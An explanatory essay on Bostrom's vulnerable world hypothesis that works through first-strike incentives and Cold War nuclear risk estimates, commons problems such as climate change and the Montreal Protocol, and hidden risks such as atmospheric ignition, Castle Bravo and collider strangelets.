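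With secure second-strike forces, the expected value of striking is −95 − 5*p*. This is lower than the expected value of not striking, −100*p*, unless *p* is 1, when the two are equal. Striking is therefore never better, even for a government that is sure it is about to be attacked.

In the vulnerable case, both states still prefer peace to a successful attack, so they can keep the peace as long as each trusts the other. Trust would no longer be enough if conquest became profitable. Bostrom imagines this happening through manufacturing or energy technologies that make physical resources much more valuable, or through population growth that makes farmland vital again. Some scholars of international relations believe that conquest is much less profitable in post-industrial economies than it once was, and that this has helped to keep the peace, though others disagree. If striking alone were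 worth +5 instead of −10, striking would be better at every value of *p*, and each state would gain by attacking even if it were certain that the other would wait.

### Gambles, and rulers who kill their own people

Bostrom also includes actions that only risk devastation. These create a risk externality, because the actor gains the advantage while others who had no say in the decision share the risk. A government that does not want a disaster might still run a dangerous experiment because it fears that a rival will run it first. The United States might have done this if its scientists had found a small chance that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligent machines could put developers in the same position.

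This extension is reasonable but fits a little awkwardly with the vulnerable world hypothesis, which is about capabilities that make devastation "extremely likely". A single gamble with a 1 per cent chance of disaster doesn't meet that standard. If states kept taking such gambles independently, disaster would become more likely than not after about 70 gambles and 95 per cent likely after about 300. A gamble therefore makes the world vulnerable in the strict sense only if the chance of disaster is high or the incentive lasts long enough for actors to take it many times.

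Bostrom describes a special case in which several regimes might together reach the threshold of devastation by each killing a large part of its own population to keep power or gain resources. They would almost certainly have to do it together, because the threshold is about 1.2 billion deaths, and only India and China have that many inhabitants.

At present, killing on this scale would usually harm the ruler, because it would provoke revolts and ruin the economy. Bostrom imagines technology removing both restraints, with a centralized AI police force that could suppress any resistance and robots that could replace the dead workers. But he thinks the same technology would often weaken the motive. A ruler with such a police force could stay in power without mass killing, and an automated economy might be so rich that a small share of national income would give everyone a high standard of living.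 This reply works for greedy or frightened rulers, but it is less reassuring about rulers who hate part of their population. Their motives, however, would be closer to those of the apocalyptic residual than to the ordinary incentives of Type-2a.

### How lucky the Cold War was

Whether real nuclear arsenals come close to a Type-2a vulnerability depends partly on how near the superpowers came to war. Bostrom leaves this open. He cites an estimate that the chance of avoiding nuclear war was below 50 per cent, but he also cites the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who considered the danger very low throughout the Cold War.

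The estimate comes from Carl Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2013), which used Bayesian statistics, a method of revising an initial estimate in light of evidence. For the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Lundgren started with the opinions of two participants. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at 1 per cent. Lundgren took the midpoint, 21.3 per cent, and lowered it because neither a war nor a major military provocation had occurred. He treated all the other Cold War crises together as equal in danger to one more Cuban crisis. This gave a 14.3 per cent chance that some crisis would have led to deliberate nuclear war.

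False alarms and accidents added to the risk. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he had no hard evidence and was breaking standard procedure. He was right, as sunlight had triggered the satellite's sensors. Lundgren counts this as the one occasion when a command system mistook a mishap for an attack, and puts the risk of war by mishap at 34.9 per cent. Without the Petrov incident, his figure drops to 14.6 per cent, so the estimate depends heavily on how that incident is classified.

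Combining crises and mishaps, Lundgren finds a 44.3 per cent risk of nuclear war during the Cold War, which would make survival slightly more likely than not. His other main figure, 60.9 per cent, allows for the chance that there could have been more or fewer crises and mishaps than occurred, and adds the risk that a conventional world war would have turned nuclear. Only this higher figure fits Bostrom's description of the estimate. It ranged from 16.4 to 94.7 per cent when Lundgren changed all his main assumptions by a factor of two in the favorable or unfavorable direction. Many of those assumptions are his own judgments, such as a 40 per cent chance of war if Petrov had not called the alarm false.

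Lundgren's comparison between periods is more useful for understanding Type-2a than his totals. He assumes that from about 1976 the superpowers were under severe pressure to launch on warning, because they feared losing their missiles on the ground and had fifteen minutes or less to decide. He puts the risk of nuclear war at 14.1 per cent in the actual Cuban crisis and at 36.9 per cent in a similar crisis in the later period, when the political dispute would have been the same but the weapons would have left less time to correct a mistake.

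Even a crude estimate of the risk is useful, because the engineer Martin Hellman notes that a failure rate for deterrence of one in 100 million per year would be acceptable, while 1 per cent per year would not. At 1 per cent, the chance of nuclear war within an 80-year lifetime is about 55 per cent. Lundgren's lower total is equivalent to 1.3 per cent for each year of the Cold War, and a risk that stayed at that level for two centuries would make war about 93 per cent likely. On those numbers, the real arsenals could be a slow Type-2a vulnerability, provided that a nuclear war would count as devastation. Lundgren considers a war that kills 300 million people, about 8 per cent of the average Cold War population, and one that kills 3 billion if nuclear winter follows. Without nuclear winter, the war would fall short of Bostrom's death threshold, though it might still meet his economic one.

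Waltz and Mueller reject this picture for opposite reasons. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argues that the weapons themselves keep the peace. Leaders who are optimistic about winning will risk a conventional war, but in a nuclear war they can't be sure their country will survive, so even a large error about the enemy's strength doesn't change their decision. He expects this to make states extremely cautious, and in *Nuclear myths and political realities* (1990) he still called nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace".

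Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), argues that the peace between the superpowers would have held without nuclear weapons, because both were content with what they had after 1945 and remembered the Second World War. He compares a nuclear war to a jump from the fiftieth floor and a repeat of the Second World War to a jump from the fifth. The higher jump is more frightening, but anyone who finds life even slightly satisfying will avoid both. *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order* fairly objects that nobody can prove or disprove a claim about a history that didn't happen.

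Waltz's argument offers little reassurance about Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, because his optimism depends on the ability to retaliate, which that scenario removes. He accepts that if each side can destroy the other's forces in one surprise attack, both have a strong incentive to strike first.

Mueller separates crisis stability, in which neither side could gain by attacking first, from general stability, in which both sides greatly prefer peace whatever the military balance. His example is the United States, which could attack Canada at any time without fear of serious retaliation, but there is no danger that it will. War would disrupt trade, leave Americans occupying a vast and resentful country, and cause political turmoil at home. Mueller concludes that being able to win a war is dangerous only if a state could also profit from it. He adds that accurate multiple-warhead missiles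 had probably weakened crisis stability between the superpowers in the 25 years before he wrote, while relations between them had become calmer.

The Canadian example doesn't refute Bostrom's definition, which requires an incentive as well as an ability. But Mueller gives a good reason to think few military inventions would meet it. In the terms of the illustration, he believes that *p* is close to zero and that the losses from even a victorious attack far exceed 10. This was plausible for two contented superpowers, but we can infer less from it about a future in which a major power wants another country's territory.

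### Binding the great powers

Bostrom's remedy for Type-2a is global governance strong enough to control the most powerful states even when their vital interests are at stake. Given such governance, he calls it "trivial" to solve the problem by prohibiting every state from using the technology destructively. A global authority could order states to dismantle all their nuclear weapons, then carry out inspections as intrusive as necessary to check that they had complied. It could also keep its own arsenal as insurance against cheating. In the illustration, the authority could use this arsenal to retaliate on behalf of a disarmed victim, which would push the payoff for striking alone back toward −95.

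Better surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but Bostrom finds it equally plausible that stronger domestic control, the remedy for Type-1, would make conflict between states more dangerous. He observes that the bloodiest interstate wars have depended on the modern state's capacity to collect taxes, conscript soldiers and spread propaganda.

The governance Bostrom has in mind would have to prevent wars between great powers and stop races to build weapons of mass destruction, but it wouldn't need to make states cooperate on other matters or be fully legitimate. For the purposes of the vulnerable world hypothesis, one superpower could provide it if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. Waltz's account of preventive war suggests a serious problem with relying on a superpower. A strong state that sees its advantage slipping may attack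 while it still can, so the rise of a dominant power could itself create an incentive for a first strike.

Bostrom acknowledges other dangers of a world government. It would reduce useful competition and diversity among states, and it would create a single point of failure, since a harmful ideology or special interest that captured it might never permit the experiments that could reveal a better system. People might regard such a distant institution as illegitimate, and its bureaucracy might become rigid or drift away from the public interest. The benefits he lists include fewer wars, lower military spending and more trade. He doesn't say whether they outweigh the dangers.

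The record of disarmament gives reason to doubt that states would create such an authority in time. All sides in the Cold War accepted that the threat of annihilation was real. Scrapping most of their weapons would have reduced it substantially and saved money, as Bostrom puts the world's spending on nuclear arms at well over $10 trillion. Instead, the superpowers built up a combined stockpile that peaked at 70,000 warheads in 1986, and several decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Efforts to stop the weapons from spreading went better. Only nine states had them when Bostrom wrote, which he credits partly to international treaties. But the treaties mostly involved weaker states agreeing to go without, which is easier to achieve than persuading the strongest to disarm.

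Bostrom doubts the optimistic view that states would have cooperated if the danger had been greater. A technology that makes attack more rewarding also makes cheating on a treaty more rewarding, so agreements may be hardest to reach in the worst cases. Talks can also take decades, and protection could be needed very soon after a vulnerability is recognized.

Partial disarmament can also give both sides a stronger reason to strike first. Schelling, in *The strategy of conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), pointed out that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual case for limiting missiles. Suppose a country needs 20 surviving missiles to deter an enemy whose first strike would destroy 90 per cent of the country's missiles. If it had 200 missiles, 20 would survive, but under a treaty limit of 100 only 10 would.

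Schelling favored more modest cooperation. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, a Cold War essay that the journal *Daedalus* reprinted in 2005, he argued that rivals could work together to prevent surprise attack without giving up their own military policies. This requires no world government, because a state benefits when its enemy feels secure enough not to strike first. But in Bostrom's scenario, no available technology can make either side's forces secure, so the rivals would have much less to offer each other.

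### Changing the outlook of a few states

Bostrom thinks that changing preferences could help more here than in Type-1, where halving the apocalyptic residual would lower the risk only slightly. A Type-2a vulnerability may involve just two superpowers or a handful of states, so a more peaceful attitude in even a few of them could help a great deal. He says "safe first strike" would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

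In the illustration, if each government's estimate of *p* fell from 20 to 15 per cent, waiting would become the better choice for both, even though the weapons were just as vulnerable as before. Compounding would then favor peace, because each side would also have less reason to worry that the other might attack out of fear. Greater trust would not help if conquest had become profitable. States would then refrain only if they cared enough about their victims or their own reputations to give up a real gain.

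History offers some evidence that such changes are possible. Mueller points out that Sweden was once a warlike great power but gave up competing with the others in 1721, a few years after Holland did. France and Germany fought or prepared to fight each other for centuries, but by the time he wrote they had lived side by side for over forty years with no sign of war. These shifts were slow or followed terrible wars, and nobody knows how to produce them on demand.

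Friendlier dispositions can also fail where they are most needed. Mueller himself allows that an aggressive fanatic like Hitler could come to power in a major state, or that a state could go to war because it desperately feared it was losing an arms race. Bostrom regards friendlier dispositions as a useful supplement to global governance and urges states to build stronger ways of settling disputes while relations are still relatively peaceful.

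## Type-2b: small harms that add up to devastation

Bostrom defines a Type-2b vulnerability as one where technology has reached a level at which "a great many actors face incentives to take some slightly damaging action", and these actions together devastate civilization if the world stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. No one has to order an attack. The actors can be ordinary people going about their business, and each person's action would be harmless if few others did the same.

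### Worse global warming

Bostrom's main example, "worse global warming", is a hypothetical world in which the transient climate sensitivity is several times higher than it really is. This quantity measures how much the Earth's surface warms over the medium term in response to a given change, such as a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. When Bostrom wrote, typical forecasts put the average temperature in 2100 at 3 to 4.5°C above its level in 2000 if the world took no significant action to cut emissions. In the hypothetical world, emissions that would really cause 3°C of warming would cause 15 or 20°C.

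Other changes could make the problem worse. Fossil fuels might have been more plentiful and cheaper to extract, and clean energy more expensive and harder to develop. Greenhouse gases might also have built up for a long time with little visible effect before temperatures shot up, so people would have seen little reason to cut emissions until it was too late. Bostrom adds that warming might threaten civilization only if geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight back into space) were also infeasible. Otherwise, a single capable government might use it to cancel much of the warming.

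In a note, Bostrom concedes that civilization could probably never have arisen on a planet with such a sensitive climate. Carbon dioxide reached about 4,000 parts per million in the Cambrian period, roughly ten times the present level, which in such a climate would presumably have disrupted the evolution of complex life. He therefore offers a more realistic variant based on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs damage the ozone layer and, kilogram for kilogram, are also very potent greenhouse gases. Bostrom imagines a world in which industry had found far more uses for them and their effect on the climate was dramatic but delayed. Since CFCs hardly occur in nature, the long survival of life on Earth would be no evidence that they were safe.

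Scientists now expect much less warming than in either scenario. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projected 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries fully deliver their latest pledges (Al-Monitor, *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action*, 2026). Climate Action Tracker, an independent research group, projects 2.7°C under current policies (*Warming Projections Global Update*, 2026). These figures measure warming from pre-industrial times. About 0.7°C of it had already happened by 2000, so UNEP's 2.8°C is only about 2°C on the scale that Bostrom used. His range of 3 to 4.5°C is higher partly because it assumes no significant climate action.

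### How it differs from Type-2a

Type-2b, like Type-2a, depends on incentives with wide appeal. Bostrom points out that global warming would not be a problem if only a small fraction of the people who can drive cars or cut down trees did so. A great many do, for ordinary reasons such as money and convenience.

In Type-2a, a single government can devastate civilization, whereas in Type-2b no single actor can, even on purpose. A driver who hated humanity would add no more to "worse global warming" than one who didn't, so the apocalyptic residual hardly matters here. Bostrom says that greater caution by a single actor would likewise do "basically nothing".

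The ecologist Garrett Hardin described this structure in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). A herder who adds a cow to a shared pasture keeps the whole profit, but all the herders share the damage from overgrazing. Each has reason to add another cow, and together they ruin the pasture. Type-2b also requires the combined harm to reach a very high threshold, civilizational devastation. When the Newfoundland cod fishery collapsed in 1992, about 30,000 people lost their work, which is far below that threshold. Very few tragedies of the commons come close to it, so Hardin's argument alone gives little reason to expect one that does.

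### How much people would give up

Bostrom asks readers to imagine a private action, open to almost everyone, that saves each person who takes it a fraction X of their annual income. If half the world's people take it, civilization is devastated. Few people would take it if X were zero, and more would as X rose. He thinks an X of less than 1 per cent would plausibly be enough for half of humanity to take it.

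Most people give little to global charity, which he takes as evidence that the figure is well below 1 per cent. But he notes that people may sacrifice more to avoid contributing to a disaster than to do good, which would weaken this evidence. Someone who gives nothing to famine relief might still refuse a large payment to help cause a famine.

Suppose the tipping point is a private gain from the technology of 1 per cent of income, and a dramatic rise in altruism doubles it to 2 per cent. This would save civilization only if the actual gain lay between 1 and 2 per cent. With a smaller gain, most people would have refrained anyway, and with a larger one, too many would still use the technology. If the gain were equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100 per cent of income, the rise in altruism would prevent about 15 per cent of the disasters.

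An example with invented numbers shows how weak the incentive to refrain is. Eight billion people each earn $12,000 a year, and anyone who takes the harmful action gains 1 per cent, or $120. The harm grows in proportion to the number of people who act. When 4 billion people act, everyone loses $6,000, or half their income. The total loss is $48 trillion, so each act costs humanity $12,000. But that cost is spread over 8 billion people, so the actor's own share is about $0.0000015.

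| People who act | Loss to everyone | Net result for a person who acts | Net result for a person who refrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | $600 | −$480 | −$600 |
| 4 billion | $6,000 | −$5,880 | −$6,000 |
| Nearly 8 billion | $12,000 | −$11,880 | −$12,000 |

A person who acts ends up $120 better off than one who refrains, whatever the others do. Very little altruism would be enough to change the decision, since someone who cared about a stranger's dollar just over 1 per cent as much as their own would refuse to do $12,000 of harm for $120. But the harm is spread across billions of strangers who each lose a tiny amount, so nobody sees the total.

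The actual damage might come suddenly, when the number of people acting passed some limit, in which case almost every individual act would make no difference. But a person who had no idea how many others would act would have a one in 8 billion chance of pushing the number past the limit and causing the full $48 trillion loss, so the expected cost of the act would still be $6,000.

### Why penalties work better here

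Fines and taxes can deter people when altruism doesn't. In the example, a tax slightly above $120 makes the action unprofitable, although the action does a hundred times that much harm. If the authorities caught only one offender in ten, a fine of just over $1,200 would have the same effect on anyone who considered the chance of being caught.

Bostrom concludes that "worse global warming" would not require the intense surveillance he considers for Type-1. Emissions take time to reach dangerous levels, so a government can punish polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter much if a few escape. If 5 per cent of people in the example ignored the law, everyone would lose $600, a tenth of the loss that would halve world income. In Type-1, by contrast, penalties don't deter some attackers, and one of them may be enough to cause devastation.

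Governments still have to agree to impose the penalties, and some may prefer to let other countries bear the cost. As with Type-2a, Bostrom proposes strong global governance, which could compel every state to do its part.

The example suggests that large countries might sometimes act alone. A country with more than 1 per cent of the world's people bears more than $120 of the harm from each act, so it gains by banning the action at home even if no other country does. Countries of that size contain about two-thirds of humanity. If they all banned the action, fewer than 3 billion people would still be free to take it, and the loss would stay below half of world income. If the gain were 10 per cent of income instead of 1 per cent, only India and China would be large enough to benefit from acting alone, and more than 5 billion people would still be free to do the damage. This reasoning assumes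 that governments serve their average citizen and can enforce their laws. Even so, the example shows that a Type-2b vulnerability needs a large private gain, or many governments that neglect their own people's interests.

### Runaway mob

Penalties after the fact would help much less in "runaway mob", another of Bostrom's Type-2b scenarios. A mob forms and kills everyone it meets who refuses to join, so it keeps growing and becomes harder to resist. Bostrom compares this with Munz and colleagues' 2009 mathematical model of a zombie outbreak.

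The scenario fits the definition, but imperfectly. A murder is "slightly damaging" only compared with the fall of civilization, and a mob of millions looks more like one powerful actor than many insignificant ones. Still, no single member could devastate civilization, and most join for the ordinary reason that they want to stay alive.

In "worse global warming", burning coal is profitable no matter how many other people burn it. In "runaway mob", the pressure to join grows as more people join. People can safely refuse to join a mob of twenty if the police are nearby, but not a mob of a hundred thousand. The threat of prison next year does little to deter someone who faces death today for refusing, and the mob may have overrun the courts by then. The best time to stop the mob is at the start, so Bostrom thinks better surveillance and social control could be important in this scenario.

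Bostrom worries that new technology could change how easily such bad social patterns form and how hard they are to undo, though he doesn't expect a literal mob of this kind. Many states already struggle to control organized crime. He suggests that a "cryptoeconomic" invention, a system that uses cryptography and automatic rewards to steer people's behavior, might let criminal enterprises grow much larger or do much more damage. He gives no example of how it would work, and this suggestion is the most speculative part of his account of Type-2b.

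### Pastures, ozone and the climate

People have often managed shared resources better than Hardin's herders. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected many cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter, and the official who enforced it could keep half of each fine. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, users who took part in making the rules, and penalties that started small and rose for repeat offenders.

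These villagers had advantages that humanity as a whole lacks: they knew one another, could exclude outsiders, and could watch the pasture. Ostrom and her colleagues acknowledged in *Revisiting the Commons* (1999) that lessons from such communities are hard to apply globally, partly because there is only one planet to experiment on. Still, a global agreement needs the consent of about 200 governments, which already have police and tax collectors, rather than 8 billion individuals.

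The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that countries can cooperate to stop small harms from adding up. It phased out CFCs to protect the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising again, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell within a few years. The violation did limited harm and there was time to correct it, much as Bostrom would expect of a Type-2b problem.

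Bostrom mentions the treaty in a note as a success, contrasting it with the world's poor record on global warming. The treaty is good evidence that governments can solve a global commons problem without leaving the semi-anarchic default condition. But this problem was easy, because a few companies made most of the CFCs and could sell substitutes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the United States, like the large countries in the example above, expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone. Governments also had a clear warning in 1985 from the ozone hole over Antarctica, which they would not have in Bostrom's delayed version of the CFC scenario.

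Climate change is a harder test, because fossil fuels are useful almost everywhere. In 2019 Bostrom wrote that efforts to curb emissions had not achieved much on a global scale. The climate news site Carbon Brief reports in *UNEP* (2026) that emissions growth has slowed, from an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. The UN summary that the blog Desdemona Despair reprinted in *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. But it also shows that 63 countries cut their annual emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tons over the past decade, while 124 countries raised theirs by 7.2 billion.

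Cooperation between governments has been weak. Their latest pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035, whereas the most ambitious path that UNEP still considers possible requires 45 per cent. In its *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025), UNEP lowered its projection of warming under current policies from 3.1 to 2.8°C, but attributed some of the progress in its projections to changes in method and expected the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement to cancel about 0.1°C of the improvement. Climate Action Tracker judges that climate action has "essentially stalled" for five years, and the UN talks in November 2026 ended without an overall pact, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

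This record supports Bostrom's doubts about voluntary cooperation, but some of the progress did not depend on it. Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts of the past decade. In his model, cheap clean energy lowers X, the private gain from doing harm, so it changes the behavior of selfish people as well as generous ones. This solution is largely unavailable in Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, where clean energy is expensive and fossil fuel is cheap.

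## Type-0: catastrophe from a hidden risk

Bostrom defines a Type-0 vulnerability as one where some technology "carries a hidden risk" and "the default outcome when it is discovered is inadvertent civilizational devastation". The people who cause the disaster wrongly believe that what they are doing is worth the risk. A driver in the "worse global warming" scenario, by contrast, could find out that each trip does a little harm. In a note, Bostrom calls Type-0 the limiting case of Type-1, because the number of ill-intentioned people it requires is zero. Normally responsible people can cause the devastation even after giving the technology an ordinary amount of scrutiny.

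### Atmospheric ignition and Castle Bravo

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, as Wiescher and Langanke recount in *Manhattan Project Astrophysics* (2024). The bomb would heat the air to temperatures like those at the center of the Sun. Nitrogen nuclei might then fuse, and the heat they released might make their neighbors fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller took the idea to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the bomb project's theoretical division. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior about it and ordered further calculations.

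Such a fire can spread only if fusion heats each new region of air faster than the region loses energy. Most of the loss comes from electrons in the hot gas, which give off radiation that escapes because air is transparent to it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the comparison in August 1946. Where they lacked data, they deliberately overestimated the danger, for instance by assuming that two nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains was lowest, about 1.6, at around 100 billion degrees, but no bomb then under consideration could make enough air that hot.

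The report ended less confidently, in a passage Bostrom quotes, by giving "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundation" as reasons for further work. By then the United States had exploded five atomic bombs, starting with the Trinity test in July 1945, without igniting the atmosphere. The calculations that reassured people before Trinity may have differed from this later version. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, ruled out a self-spreading explosion in either the air or the sea. Igniting the sea would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as seawater contains.

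A later calculation underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated the bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The designers misjudged the fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. They wanted lithium-6, but it was in short supply and made up only 40 per cent of the lithium, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. They assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would contribute nothing. But fast neutrons split lithium-7 too, which produced more material for fusion, and the lithium-7 supplied more energy than the lithium-6. This is the usual explanation, although the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) notes that the exact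 reasons for the error remain classified.

Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands, and the authorities evacuated 236 islanders. The fallout also contaminated the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

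The true yield was almost double the top of the designers' range. That range reflected only their uncertainty about the reactions they had included, so it could not account for one they had left out.

Bostrom combines the two episodes in a scenario he calls "Castle Bravissimo", in which a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and this was as easy to overlook as the contribution of lithium-7. Human history and all other life on Earth would then have ended in 1945. He considers it lucky that the physicists made their mistake about Castle Bravo and not about Trinity.

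The comparison somewhat overstates the luck. The designers of Castle Bravo made a best estimate, whereas the ignition report used assumptions that favored ignition. Castle Bravo produced 2.5 times its predicted yield. An error of that size would have eliminated the narrowest margin in the ignition report, but not the much wider margins at lower temperatures. Castle Bravo does show that excellent physicists could miss an entire reaction while working on a problem they knew to be dangerous.

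### Bad luck rather than poor coordination

Many accidents would fit a loose reading of the definition, so Bostrom adds the condition that the disaster must come from bad luck and not from a failure of coordination. In such a case, the key actors would have gone ahead even if they could have coordinated adequately, because they believed the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

He tests this condition on a variant of "Castle Bravissimo". Suppose careful calculations had found a 1 per cent chance that a bomb would ignite the air and oceans, and that ten more years of study would settle the question. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted everyone to wait those ten years. But they would also have feared that Germany had an advanced bomb project and that a 1 per cent risk would not stop Hitler. They might therefore have tested the bomb to keep Germany from being the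 only country with one.

Bostrom classes this version as Type-2a, even though nobody would have intended to set the atmosphere on fire, because powerful actors had an incentive to impose a risk on everyone else. A united world would have waited. If the physicists had instead wrongly concluded that there was no risk, a united world would also have gone ahead, and the same explosion would be a Type-0 case.

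Bostrom leaves open what the American leaders would have done, but there is some evidence that they would have stopped. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior physicists, who later said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk igniting the atmosphere. He put the acceptable limit at about three chances in a million, and 1 per cent is more than 3,000 times as high. This evidence is weak because it is one man's recollection, given years after the bomb had proved not to ignite the atmosphere, and he never had to make the decision.

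The fear about Hitler may also have been mistaken. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, suggested that the physicist Werner Heisenberg had discussed a runaway chain reaction with Hitler, and that this may have further reduced Hitler's interest in the bomb. Germany had already surrendered by the time of the Trinity test.

### Surprising strangelets

A clearer example from Bostrom is "surprising strangelets", a scenario in which a particle physics experiment turns the Earth into strange matter. Physicists have also analyzed related fears that a collider might create a stable black hole or cause empty space to decay into a lower-energy state. Bostrom included disasters of this kind in his 2002 list of existential risks.

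The nuclei of ordinary atoms contain two kinds of quark, called up and down. Strange matter would contain a third, the strange quark, and some theorists have speculated that it might be more stable than ordinary matter. A strangelet is a small lump of it. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, examined the danger for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York that smashes gold nuclei together. They found that four things would all have to be true:

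- Large amounts of strange matter are stable without outside pressure.
- Very small lumps last long enough to matter.
- A collision between heavy nuclei can produce such a lump.
- The lump has a negative electric charge.

The charge is crucial because nuclei are positive, so a positive strangelet would repel them, while a negative one would pull them in, convert them and grow. Jaffe and colleagues considered each condition unlikely and knew of no plausible reason to expect the last two to hold.

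The collider case is closer to pure bad luck because no rival laboratory was pressuring anyone to go ahead. But Bostrom admits in a note that coordination problems might affect even this case. The officials who fund colliders may value scientific curiosity more, and safety less, than the public that pays for them. Countries may also build colliders partly for prestige. A world that had settled these conflicts of interest might build fewer colliders, though it would probably still build some.

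### What the collider studies concluded

Jaffe and colleagues saw no reason to delay the Brookhaven machine. Besides theory, they used evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. They estimated that iron nuclei had collided about 10²⁸ times on the Moon's surface, at the energies of an earlier Brookhaven accelerator, without turning the Moon into strange matter. The new collider would produce only about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in its lifetime.

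This argument fails under certain pessimistic assumptions. A strangelet created when a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus would fly on at great speed and might break up before doing any harm, whereas one created by a collider's head-on beams could be almost at rest. The lunar figures are also for iron, so they would not rule out the danger if only gold nuclei make strangelets. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that such assumptions would remove the lunar evidence, but called the assumptions implausible and argued that removing reassuring evidence does not make the danger any more likely.

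The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, raised the question again at higher energies. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays striking Earth had already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programs. They expected the LHC to produce fewer strangelets than the Brookhaven collider, if strangelets exist.

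The review gave several reasons to think black holes would not be dangerous. Any that formed should evaporate almost at once. If some were stable, cosmic rays would have made them too, and those with an electric charge would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, which still exist. Uncharged ones might pass through a planet, but very dense stars would stop them, and such stars have also survived. The review found "no basis for any conceivable threat".

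Some of the reasoning behind these assurances changed. In 1999 the physicist Frank Wilczek, one of Jaffe's co-authors, argued that existing accelerators could not make black holes. Advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Physicists still concluded that colliders were safe, but they had to support that conclusion with other arguments.

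### When the safety argument is wrong

Bostrom says that the chance of a strangelet disaster is "completely negligible" according to existing analysis. He adds that if one did happen, a hidden flaw in the analysis would be a far more likely explanation than bad luck, a point he takes from *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008).

A safety report gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. The full probability is

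P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion, its argument has a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The first term is then just under one in a billion, and the second is one in a million (one in a thousand times one in a thousand). The total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

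| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is flawed | Total risk when the report says one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |

One in a thousand is not too high an estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical study of biomedical papers, which suggested that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of calculation from errors in the model and errors in the underlying theory. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model, because the physicists understood the relevant theory but left out a reaction. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was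 a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within.

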